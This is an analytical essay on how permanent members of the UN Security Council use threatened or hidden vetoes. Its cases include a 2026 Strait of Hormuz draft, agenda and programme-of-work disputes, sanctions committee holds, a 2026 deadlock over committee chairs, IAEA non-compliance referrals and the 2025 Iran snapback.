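Nahory's claim about the motive is more convincing for Chechnya than for Northern Ireland. The 1998 peace agreement had ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, so the United Kingdom could argue in good faith that the label was out of date, whereas Russian forces were still fighting in Chechnya. Either government could have objected to the label without intending to veto a resolution on protecting children, and France may have given way to keep the Council united.

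### The Strait of Hormuz draft

The Hormuz negotiation is better documented because journalists saw several of the drafts and the General Assembly debated the veto afterwards. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran struck merchant ships and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Bahrain, an elected member, drafted a resolution with Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Bahrain circulated the first version on 21 March and revised it six times before the vote on 7 April.

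| Version | Use of force | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 21 March | Authorised "all necessary means" in and around the strait, with no end date | Invoked Chapter VII; threatened sanctions |
| Revision reported on 1 April | Authorised "all necessary means commensurate with the circumstances" | No mention of Chapter VII |
| First draft in blue, 2 April | Authorised defensive means only, in the strait and adjacent waters, for at least six months | No mention of Chapter VII |
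| Final draft in blue, 6 April | No authorisation; "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts | No mention of Chapter VII; ready to "consider further measures" |

Bahrain first tried to remove the draft's reference to Chapter VII while keeping "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for permitting military force. Irish (2026) reported in *Bahrain circulates revised UN Hormuz draft, drops binding enforcement* that the revised text still covered the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, including territorial waters. China and Russia said the changes didn't meet their concerns. The legal effect had changed less than the wording, since the draft still authorised force and declared Iran's actions a threat to international peace and security.

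On 1 April, China, Russia and France objected before the silence procedure's noon deadline. Bahrain's ambassador told reporters that the text still needed "a lot of work" (Brunnstrom and Irish, 2026, *Bahrain's Hormuz resolution runs into fresh obstacles at UN*). France asked for closed consultations the same day. It wanted force limited to defensive purposes, and Bahrain adopted France's wording, "all defensive means necessary". The Associated Press obtained this version on 2 April and reported, in a story carried by Newsday, that it allowed defensive but not offensive action.

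Bahrain put that version in blue for a vote on 3 April, then postponed the vote. Two diplomats confirmed the postponement anonymously because the consultations were private (Arab News, *Bahrain postpones vote on UN resolution aimed at reopening Strait of Hormuz*). Over the following days Bahrain replaced the authorisation with encouragement to escort ships, partly using language from a rival draft that France had shown to a few members but never formally proposed.

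Delegates from both sides later confirmed the main changes. Kuwait, speaking for the sponsors in the General Assembly on 16 April, described nearly three weeks of consultations, six versions of the draft and more than one postponed vote. Russia acknowledged that Bahrain had removed the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures", but said this "did not solve this problem". The summary of the vote in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) describes a draft that would have strongly encouraged defensive coordination. The summary doesn't mention any authorisation of force.

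Journalists also reported directly on why Bahrain made these changes. Del Valle, in *New UNSC draft on Hormuz eases off threats of force*, wrote that supporters removed the language on force to avoid vetoes by Russia or China. According to Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, supporters hoped that both countries would abstain. Eleven members voted for the final text, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China voted against it.

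The sponsors gave up their main demand, but the draft was still vetoed. In the terms of the example, they treated the weaker text as much safer than it was. China and Russia had already signaled their opposition by asking Bahrain not to proceed and objecting that the draft ignored the American and Israeli attacks that had started the war. No limit on the use of force could answer that objection. Bahrain's last additions, which called for de-escalation and a return to diplomacy, came closer to answering it but still didn't blame the United States or Israel.

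The official record understates how much the opposition achieved. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), in a table updated in August 2026, lists one draft on the strait that China and Russia vetoed. That draft contains a request for escorts, with no sign that the sponsors had originally asked for permission to use force. The entry doesn't mention France, which secured the change from "all necessary" to "all defensive" means and then voted in favour. France certainly helped weaken the draft, but no report shows that it threatened a veto, so its opposition may not have been a hidden veto.

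### Is this just ordinary bargaining?

Much of what happened to the Hormuz draft would look normal in any negotiation, and several changes came from members without a veto. The three African members asked for due regard to the safety of navigation, and Colombia helped soften the threat of sanctions and add a requirement to respect humanitarian law. Greece supported France's demand for a defensive mandate. A vague authorisation to use force could have been dangerous, and the members that asked for limits may have improved the text.

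Defenders of the veto can also argue that the Council should not adopt what a great power won't accept. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015) notes that most states at the 1945 San Francisco conference saw the value of agreement among the major powers on enforcement, because those powers' armed forces would probably have to carry it out. The permanent members also wanted to keep the Council from acting against one of them and damaging their relations with each other. On this view, a threatened veto is useful because sponsors learn early which text has a chance of being carried out, and everyone avoids a public quarrel.

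Russia's experience with Libya lends some support to this argument. In 2011 Russia abstained on resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect civilians, and later complained that NATO had used it to bring down the Libyan government. Russia cited that resolution in explaining its Hormuz veto. Members who expect others to stretch a mandate have good reason to insist on narrow wording before they let a resolution pass.

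Permanent members have more bargaining power than elected members because each can veto a draft. Colombia and Pakistan withheld their votes from the Hormuz draft, but this didn't change the result. With all five permanent members in favour, seven elected members would have had to withhold their votes to defeat it. China or Russia could defeat it alone by voting against it. An elected member that wants a concession therefore has to persuade others that its objection is right or that unanimity is worth the concession, while a permanent member can get the same concession without persuading anyone.

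This advantage also lets permanent members ask for things that have nothing to do with making a resolution work. Nahory reports that in 1999 the United States and Russia apparently traded a threatened Russian veto on Iraq for inaction on Chechnya. In 1996 France opposed Kofi Annan's candidacy for Secretary-General in the secret straw polls, but changed its vote after every other member had backed him and, reportedly, after he had agreed to appoint a French national to lead UN peacekeeping. Both accounts rest on unofficial information, but if they are right, the permanent members used their vetoes to bargain for unrelated concessions.

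The 1945 argument doesn't cover every use of the veto either. States at San Francisco were far less willing to accept a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes, which didn't require a great power's army. Australia proposed removing the veto from these decisions and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. According to Wouters and Ruys, France had suggested a similar limit in May 1945 but dropped the idea once it was given a permanent seat.

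So the defence of dilution is most persuasive when the objecting member would help to carry out the resolution. France was exploring an international naval mission to reopen the strait, so a mandate it could support was more useful to the sponsors than one it couldn't. China and Russia had offered no such help. Their better argument is that the resolution would have made the war worse, and both pointed out that the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire shortly after the vote. The timing is weak evidence for this, because an American ultimatum was due to expire within hours of the vote and other governments were mediating.

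Resolution 1539 is harder to defend in these terms. The United Kingdom and Russia used their position to change how the UN described conflicts on their own territory, and they weren't being asked to enforce anything abroad. The Philippines, which was on the same list and held an elected Council seat in 2004, is a possible comparison. If it asked for the same relabelling and failed, the veto would most likely explain the British and Russian success. If it got the new label too, an objection from any Council member may have been enough. Nahory names only the two permanent members as objectors.

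## Can a matter be kept from the Council, or stopped after a resolution passes?

A permanent member can object to a subject before there is a draft resolution, when members plan what to discuss, or after the Council adopts a resolution, when a committee has to carry it out. The Charter's veto doesn't apply at either stage, but several of these decisions need the agreement of all fifteen members, so a single objection can block them.

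| Decision | Agreement needed | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly programme of work | All fifteen members | Any member |
| Agenda of a single meeting | Nine votes | Nobody |
| Resolution imposing sanctions | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | A permanent member |
| A sanctions committee's listings, reports and expert appointments | All fifteen members | Any member |
| Chairs of committees and working groups | All fifteen members | Any member |

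### How a subject reaches the agenda

Every formal meeting begins with an agenda that names the subject for discussion. Normally nobody objects and the president declares the agenda adopted. If a member objects, the Council decides by a procedural vote, in which no member has a veto.

The presidency passes to a different member each month. The new president proposes a programme of work, a calendar of the month's expected meetings, which all members must agree to (Lokmat Times, 2026). Nahory describes intense negotiations in which permanent members try to keep subjects they consider taboo off the calendar.

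Members failed to agree on a programme three times between March and September 2026. DT Next reported that China and Russia objected to the American proposal in March because of the 1737 Committee, which oversees UN sanctions on Iran. Both countries objected again in June and, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods*, in September.

These failures didn't stop the Council from meeting. In March the United States instead published an unofficial "plan of work" that listed meetings on 11 of the month's 21 working days and left the rest blank. Presidents often add meetings later. About 27 percent of the Council's meetings in 2025 were added this way, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast June 2026* (2026).

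### The June 2026 programme

The main dispute in June was over a briefing on the work of the 1737 Committee, which Colombia, the Council's president that month, wanted to hold. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions on Iran have expired and that the committee no longer exists, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States maintain that the sanctions came back into force in September 2025. Security Council Report's *Security Council Plan of Work for June 2026* (2026) also records that Somalia, an elected member, objected to having an official from the UN's political mission brief a private meeting about the African Union force in the country.

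Colombia issued a plan of work and convened the Iran meeting on 9 June. Russia asked for a procedural vote on whether to hold it. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), the Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. Dawn had reported the same result when China and Russia tried to stop a discussion of the committee in March.

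The two countries could therefore keep the briefing out of an agreed calendar, but they could not stop the Council from holding it. Members may have agreed on the June calendar after the meeting, since Security Council Report's *Programme of Work* (2026) lists versions for that month whose title changes from "Plan of Work" to "Programme of Work" on the 15th.

### The double veto

In a double veto, a permanent member tries to turn a procedural question into a substantive one, which would defeat the rule on procedural votes. It first insists that the question is substantive. If others disagree, it claims a veto over the decision about which kind of question it is. If that works, it can then veto the proposal itself.

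This claim rests on a statement that China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States made at the San Francisco conference in June 1945. They said that the permanent members would have to agree on whether a matter was procedural, but that no single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute brought to its attention. The Council's president can also rule that a question is procedural. In 1959 the Italian president did so for a proposal to set up a subcommittee on Laos, and the Council treated resolution 132 as adopted even though the Soviet Union voted no.

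Nahory writes that the permanent members regard the choice of agenda items as substantive, an argument she finds implausible. Russia's conduct in June 2026 doesn't fit her description. It asked for a procedural vote and, after losing, accused Western states of "legal and procedural nihilism", but it didn't claim that its no vote had stopped the meeting. The double veto is a poor explanation for why subjects stay off the agenda now. In the two cases below, nobody forced a vote.

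### Chechnya and Sri Lanka

Peter van Walsum represented the Netherlands on the Council in 1999 and 2000, while Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya. According to Nahory, more than halfway through his term he brought up Chechnya during a debate on another subject. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, interrupted at once and made clear that Russia would block any further discussion. The president ruled van Walsum out of order, and the matter didn't come up again.

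Lavrov could not have vetoed a meeting on Chechnya if van Walsum had asked for one and found nine votes. But Russia could have vetoed any resolution that followed, so the other members had little to gain from a quarrel. The president's ruling is weaker evidence of a hidden veto than it appears, because van Walsum was speaking under a different agenda item, and a president might have stopped him whichever country he had criticised.

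During the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, government forces trapped the Tamil Tiger rebels and large numbers of civilians on a shrinking strip of coast. The Council never put the war on its agenda. China, Russia and some elected members considered it an internal matter. Members instead heard from UN officials in informal sessions and issued a press statement in May. Here too, any member could have requested a formal meeting and forced a procedural vote. Nobody did, so it isn't clear whether nine members would have supported one. If fewer than nine would have, Sri Lanka stayed off the agenda for lack of a majority, and the veto at most discouraged members from trying.

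Neither case shows that a permanent member can exclude a subject forever. In 2004 Nahory listed Sudan, Colombia, Tibet and Xinjiang among the conflicts that the Council ignored. Sudan and Colombia later became regular agenda items, and the United Kingdom now drafts the Council's texts on both. Tibet and Xinjiang are harder to imagine on the agenda because China considers them part of its territory.

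### What elected members say about self-censorship

Several people with experience of the Council have described members holding back. Curtis Ward, Jamaica's ambassador during its term in 2000 and 2001, told the Council in August 2001 that "the mere presence of the threat of the veto" determined how it worked. Nahory adds that elected members learn early in their terms that raising certain topics would have serious consequences for them, and that they avoid those topics after repeated hidden vetoes.

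*Can the UN Security Council Still Help Keep the Peace?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2024) reports similar, more recent testimony from a small group of experts and practitioners at a May 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Participants said that the veto, and even the threat of it, led elected members to censor themselves and allowed illegal situations to continue without an effective response.

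These accounts establish that self-censorship happens, but they are general. Ward described the Council's habits, and the workshop report summarises opinions rather than tracing particular abandoned texts. Measuring the effect would require knowing what an ambassador had considered proposing, why they dropped it, and whether it could have won nine votes.

Elected members do sometimes propose texts that a permanent member opposes, as they did with their three vetoed drafts on Gaza. Those drafts had a large public audience. An elected member with two years on the Council and a small staff has much less reason to spend weeks on a text that would attract little attention and might lose it a permanent member's goodwill. It may be sensible to choose a subject on which it can achieve something, even if this means nobody raises the harder ones.

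### Holds in sanctions committees

When the Council imposes sanctions, it normally creates a committee of all fifteen members. The committee decides which people and companies to put on the sanctions list, considers requests for exemptions and sends reports to the Council. It works by consensus, and the chair usually circulates proposals in writing under a silence procedure.

A member can reject a proposal or place a hold on it, which suspends the decision. A government may have a good reason for a hold, such as needing time to check the evidence against someone whose assets it would have to freeze. But a member can also use a hold to stop a decision it opposes without explaining itself in public, since committees generally publish their decisions but not pending proposals.

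Holds can make sanctions harsher as well as weaker. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods while under sanctions. The committee on Iraq had to approve many of the contracts, and according to Nahory, the United States, sometimes joined by the United Kingdom, blocked approvals. France and Russia, on the other side of the argument, blocked minor changes to the sanctions in the Council because they wanted a thorough overhaul or an end to them.

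A more recent case is the 1737 Committee's quarterly report to the Council, which the resolution that created the committee requires at least every 90 days. China held the presidency in May 2026 and preferred not to circulate the report, so Colombia circulated it after taking over in June. China and Russia then objected. At the 9 June meeting, the American representative complained that the blocked report was "an entirely factual description" of what the committee had done. Eleven members then voted to go ahead with the meeting, but a majority could not override the objections in the committee, and the Council met without the report.

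Committees also depend on panels of experts, who investigate violations and identify people who might belong on the list. The Secretary-General appoints the experts after consulting the committee, so a member that objects to the proposed names can leave a panel short of staff or empty. A panel's mandate, by contrast, comes from a resolution. Russia said in June that it would resist any attempt to revive the panel on Iran, and in September it joined China in a formal veto, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. If the two countries had only held up appointments, their opposition would have left no veto on record.

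Elected members can also place holds, so not every hold is a hidden veto. But an elected member's hold is easier to overcome. Suppose Panama blocks the listing of an arms dealer. The listing's supporters can put the name in a draft resolution, and the Council can adopt it with nine votes over Panama's objection. If Russia blocks the listing, it can also veto the resolution, so the supporters' best option may be to wait for Russia to change its mind. This difference could explain Nahory's observation that every member can block a committee decision in theory, but only permanent members do so regularly.

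### The 2026 dispute over chairs

Elected members traditionally chair the Council's sanctions committees and working groups. Chairs run meetings, brief the Council and handle requests to add or remove names from sanctions lists. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the five incoming members agree on a list of chairs among themselves and with the elected members whose terms continue, then send it to the permanent members for approval. Members treat the list as a package, so a dispute about one post delays all the others. The presidential note announcing the list also requires consensus, according to Security Council Report's *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

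Note 507 on working methods sets a target of 1 October for provisional agreement on the following year's chairs. Members have never met it. They didn't settle the 2025 chairs until 29 May 2025.

The 2026 list took longer. The permanent members had it by October 2025 but didn't respond until late December. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti sanctions committee because of tensions between President Donald Trump and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up the post in December, and several members expected a deal in January.

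The 1737 Committee then became the main obstacle. China and Russia, which don't recognise the committee, refused to accept a package that included it, while France, the United Kingdom, the United States and like-minded elected members refused to accept one that left it out. The disagreement therefore went beyond who should lead the committee, which is how Massoud (2026) described it in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

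Colombia began hosting informal talks in late March and proposed a way to fill the Iran post separately:

- All fifteen members would agree informally on a chair for the 1737 Committee and tell the Secretariat.
- The committee would meet to appoint that person, using a 1998 rule under which each sanctions committee appoints its own officers.
- The Council's president would then publish a list of all the other chairs.

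Most members agreed to the plan. This was a concession by the P3, who had strongly opposed separating the Iran post from the rest. China and Russia apparently disliked the plan because it required the 1737 Committee to meet.

The elected members called for closed consultations on 21 May, but these produced no progress. According to Security Council Report, they wrote to the president on 30 July that the impasse was damaging the Council's credibility. The members still had no agreement on 19 August, when the ten elected members and the five due to join in January made a joint statement calling the delay the longest in the Council's history (Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members (E-10)*, 2026). The comparison goes back to 1979, when the Council first recorded these appointments in a presidential note.

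Under a 2023 arrangement, the Council's president takes over the chairs' duties if members have not agreed on the chairs by 1 January. The text covers only January, but members have informally let later presidents continue. The presidents do only the urgent work. They process exemption requests and proposed listings, and between March and June 2026 they chaired seven discussions of expert reports. Sanctions committees went without briefings from UN agencies and heard from their own experts only when a report came out.

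The Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict was affected most. It negotiates conclusions on the Secretary-General's reports about how warring parties treat children, the subject on which the United Kingdom and Russia had secured softer language in 2004. It aims to adopt 14 sets of conclusions every two years. In 2025, with only half a year to negotiate, it adopted only one set, on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That left seven reports waiting, including those on Myanmar, Yemen and Somalia.

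In June Russia accused European members of holding the Council "hostage" by insisting on the 1737 Committee. Both camps had withheld their consent until the spring, but once the P3 accepted Colombia's plan, China and Russia were the main obstacle to it.

Even so, this was mostly a failure of consensus rather than a hidden veto. Nobody withdrew or weakened a draft resolution for fear of a no vote, and Denmark or Latvia could have blocked the package just as Russia did. The earlier American objection to Colombia more closely resembles a hidden veto, because a permanent member opposed a candidate in private and the candidate withdrew. But an elected member could have made the same objection under the consensus rule.

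Members might have tried to treat the appointments as procedural and settle them with nine votes. That would have broken with the practice of agreeing the list by consensus, and China or Russia might have claimed a double veto. It also wouldn't have made the 1737 Committee work, because even with a new chair, either country could still have blocked every decision.

Other remedies would limit the damage from a disagreement. Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Security Council Report's executive director, proposed separating the uncontested posts from the disputed ones (Gungor 2026, *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council*). Her organisation has also suggested letting continuing chairs keep their posts, having vice-chairs step in, or assigning posts by alphabetical order or by lot. Some members apparently want the presidents to keep doing only the minimum, because the Council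 would have less reason to agree on chairs if it functioned normally without them.

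## What happened when arms-control violations were referred to the Council?

The sanctions committee at the centre of the 2026 deadlock exists because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the Council twenty years earlier. The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept IAEA inspections under a safeguards agreement. If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the Council. These referrals are the closest precedent for a report that a state had broken an agreement on AI.

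Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Council and the General Assembly, but in practice it has a lot of freedom over timing. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, put off the report three times and made it only in September 2026. China and Russia can be outvoted on the Board, where no member has a veto, but either can still veto any resolution in the Council.

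### The four referrals

In four cases between 1993 and 2011, the Board reported a state that at least one permanent member wanted to shield from pressure.

| Referral | Board vote (for–against–abstaining) | China and Russia on the Board | What the Council produced, and how long after the referral | Formal vetoes on the referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | China against, Russia for | Presidential statement (7 days); resolution 825, without sanctions (40 days) | 0 |
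| North Korea, 12 February 2003 | 31–0–2 | China for, Russia abstained | Nothing; closed consultations (56 days) | 0 |
| Iran, 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Both for | Presidential statement (53 days); resolution 1696, with binding demands (177 days); resolution 1737, with sanctions (322 days) | 0 |
| Syria, 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Both against | Nothing; closed consultations (35 days) | 0 |

The Board also found Iraq (1991), Romania (1992) and Libya (2004) non-compliant. Those cases are weak evidence about vetoes because the Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, Romania's new government had disclosed its predecessor's breach, and Libya had just given up its weapons programme.

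Permanent members later vetoed two drafts on North Korea, neither of which was a response to a referral. In 2022 China and Russia blocked new sanctions after missile tests, and in 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions.

### North Korea, 1993 and 2003

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT in three months.

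After the Board's referral, the Council's president issued a short statement of concern. On 11 May the Council adopted resolution 825 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but didn't invoke Chapter VII or threaten sanctions. China argued that North Korea should settle the matter directly with the IAEA, the United States and South Korea. A month later, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

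China's influence is easier to see in 1994. When North Korea obstructed an inspection that March, the United States wanted a resolution, but China would accept only a presidential statement, which the Council issued on 31 March. In May North Korea began removing the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of its past plutonium production. In June the United States began consulting on a draft that would impose sanctions in phases. China opposed sanctions. That month North Korea offered to freeze its nuclear programme when former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang. The United States set its draft aside, and the two governments signed a deal in October. China's opposition may have made the offer more attractive to the United States, but the offer was reason enough to set the draft aside.

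That deal broke down in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Council the following month, with no member voting against. The United States and its allies wanted the Council to issue a statement condemning North Korea. China and Russia reportedly opposed this, and the closed consultations on 9 April ended without a statement or resolution. China, North Korea and the United States opened talks in Beijing two weeks later, and South Korea, Japan and Russia joined them in August.

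The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea for more than three years after the 2003 referral. In July 2006, after North Korea tested several missiles, Japan proposed sanctions under Chapter VII. China said it would veto the draft, and the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1695 without the reference to Chapter VII. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October. Five days later, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in resolution 1718.

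### Iran, 2006

Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme from the IAEA for almost two decades. The agency's Board found it non-compliant in September 2005 but held back the referral while France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) tried to negotiate. In January 2006 Iran restarted work on uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The five permanent members and Germany then agreed in London that the Board would report Iran to the Council, which would wait until March before acting. With that assurance, China and Russia voted for the referral.

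France and the United Kingdom first sought a presidential statement. China and Russia objected to language describing proliferation as a threat to international peace, because it could lead to Chapter VII measures. They also wanted to give Iran more than the two weeks the draft allowed. The Council left the language out of its statement of 29 March and asked the IAEA to report back in 30 days.

Resolution 1696, adopted on 31 July with only Qatar voting against, made the suspension of enrichment mandatory. It invoked Article 40, the part of Chapter VII on provisional measures, and required a further decision before any sanctions, which gave China and Russia another chance to object.

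Iran kept enriching uranium, and the E3 circulated a sanctions draft in October. Over the next two months, Russia secured an exemption for the power reactor it was building for Iran at Bushehr. The sponsors also replaced a travel ban on named officials with a request that states be vigilant and report such travel. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted this weaker text as resolution 1737, which created the 1737 Committee. The Council added sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010, including an arms embargo, and set up a panel of experts.

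### Syria, 2011

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the site, allowed the IAEA one visit and then refused further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria maintained that it was a military building with no nuclear purpose.

The Board's referral passed with the votes of 17 members, fewer than half. China and Russia voted against it. On 14 July an IAEA official briefed the Council in closed consultations, and China and Russia questioned why members should discuss a building that no longer existed. The Council issued nothing, and no member publicly proposed a resolution on the reactor.

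### How far hidden vetoes explain the results

Two of the referrals therefore ended without any Council resolution or statement, and the Iranian one led to sanctions only after the sponsors weakened several drafts. The 1993 referral also produced a weak text, resolution 825, but it isn't clear that its sponsors had started with a stronger one. China's objections probably kept sanctions out of the resolution. The United States also had a reason for restraint because it was about to negotiate with North Korea.

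The Iranian case has the best evidence of dilution. China and Russia asked for specific changes, and the sponsors made many of them to keep the permanent members united. But some of the changes may have improved the sanctions. One exempted the reactor at Bushehr, which ran on Russian fuel and sent its spent fuel back to Russia, and so was a smaller proliferation risk than Iran's own enrichment plants. The exemption also gave Russia a reason to support pressure on the rest of the programme.

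In 2003 China and Russia clearly opposed Council action on North Korea, but it's harder to call the result a hidden veto. The disputed text was a statement, which any of the fifteen members could have blocked. The United States was also invading Iraq that spring and wanted China to bring North Korea into regional talks. Doubts about the evidence don't explain the Council's inaction, since North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors. Diplomacy explains the first few months of inaction better than the next three years, when North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons and the Council still adopted no resolution on the country.

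Syria is the weakest case for a hidden veto, even though China and Russia had opposed the referral. There was room for doubt about the demolished building, and Syria had promised in May to cooperate with the agency. Sponsors might also have struggled to find nine votes. In October 2011, a draft about the Syrian government's violence against protesters received exactly nine votes from the same fifteen members, and China and Russia vetoed it. A draft about a reactor that Israel had destroyed four years earlier could easily have won fewer. Establishing a hidden veto would require evidence that some member wanted a resolution on the reactor and gave it up because it expected China and Russia to vote against it.

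The Board votes are only a rough guide to what happened next in the Council. China voted against the 1993 referral but then let a resolution pass. It voted for the 2003 referral but then opposed even a statement. A permanent member gives up little by supporting a referral, because it keeps its veto over anything the Council might do afterwards.

### Why Iran drew sanctions and Syria didn't

The most important difference between the Iranian and Syrian cases is that Iran's programme was still running. The Council could order Iran to stop enriching uranium and threaten sanctions if it didn't. In Syria the suspected reactor was gone, so a resolution could only have demanded information and access to a few related sites, and sponsors had less to gain from a long negotiation.

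From 2006, China and Russia also negotiated with Iran alongside the E3 and the United States, which gave them influence over the offers to Iran as well as the sanctions. Russia wanted to protect its reactor contract, but it didn't want Iran to acquire a bomb. Both countries also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone if the Council did nothing. Voeten's argument about outside options fits this case better than it fits the Hormuz vote, because China and Russia gained more from helping to write limited sanctions than from a veto that might not have prevented American action. They had no similar reason to compromise over Syria, where Israel had already acted.

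The Syrian case also reached the Council at a worse time. Russia was complaining that NATO had exceeded its mandate in Libya, and was determined to stop the Council from pressuring Syria, a close partner that hosted a Russian naval facility. Western members were more concerned with the killing of protesters than with the reactor.

These differences all made sanctions on Iran more likely, so we can't tell which mattered most. The North Korean case helps a little. In 2003 North Korea had an active programme and had made its breach obvious, yet the Council did nothing. An active programme was therefore not enough to produce sanctions while China and Russia were opposed. Once the 2006 nuclear test changed their position, the Council imposed sanctions in less than a week.

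### How the snapback works

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the E3, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which lifted the earlier UN sanctions and was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The Western governments feared that Iran might break the deal after the sanctions had gone, and that Russia or China would then veto any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as the snapback:

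1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is another participant's significant non-performance.
2. Within ten days, any Council member can submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it hasn't adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

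The procedure doesn't abolish the veto. It changes the draft on which members vote, so that a veto has the opposite effect.

| | Ordinary draft | Snapback draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the draft would do | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| What happens if it fails | No sanctions | The earlier sanctions return |
| Who can get its way with a veto | A permanent member that opposes sanctions | A permanent member that supports sanctions |

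Russia can extract concessions under the ordinary rule by hinting at a veto, but it has no comparable leverage under the snapback, because a failed vote brings the sanctions back.

The procedure still depends on members accepting that it was started properly. In August 2020 the United States tried to use it, although President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including the E3, replied that the United States was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no further action, and the Secretary-General said he couldn't proceed while the matter was uncertain. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other country applied them.

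### The snapback of 2025

The E3 notified the Council of Iran's non-performance on 28 August 2025, less than two months before resolution 2231 was due to expire. They argued that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The E3 had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about this stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

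China and Russia disputed the E3's right to start the process. According to Security Council Report, Russia argued that the E3 had skipped the deal's procedure for resolving disputes. Russia also accused them of chronically violating the deal themselves. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, after which Iran lost most of the economic benefits it had been promised.

The United Kingdom replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there had been significant non-performance. This is the stronger reading, because the E3, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left the deal, and the resolution does not require a state to have kept its own commitments before it notifies the Council. But China's complaint about fairness is serious. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, and Israel and the United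 States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

South Korea, which held the presidency in September, introduced the required draft on the 8th because nobody else had done so, according to Security Council Report. In the vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no, but their votes were not formal vetoes because the draft was five votes short of passing.

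China and Russia then proposed to extend resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. They pointed out that Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to resume cooperation. France answered that Iran hadn't met even a minimal demand for transparency about its enriched uranium. Slovenia wanted defined conditions attached to an extension, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines. The proposal failed on 26 September with the same result as the vote a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

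The 30 days ended the next evening. The UN Secretariat treated the old sanctions as restored from 27 September and put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Secretary-General had declined to take these steps in 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions.

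### The refusal to accept the result

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." At a meeting in March 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Russia argued that the old resolutions had lost their force in 2015, that nobody had validly revived them, and that resolution 2231 itself had expired on 18 October 2025.

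France, the United Kingdom, the United States and most other members hold that only the parts of resolution 2231 that lifted sanctions have lapsed. Governments that share this view enforce the sanctions, while China and Russia don't consider themselves bound by them. No court has ruled on the dispute.

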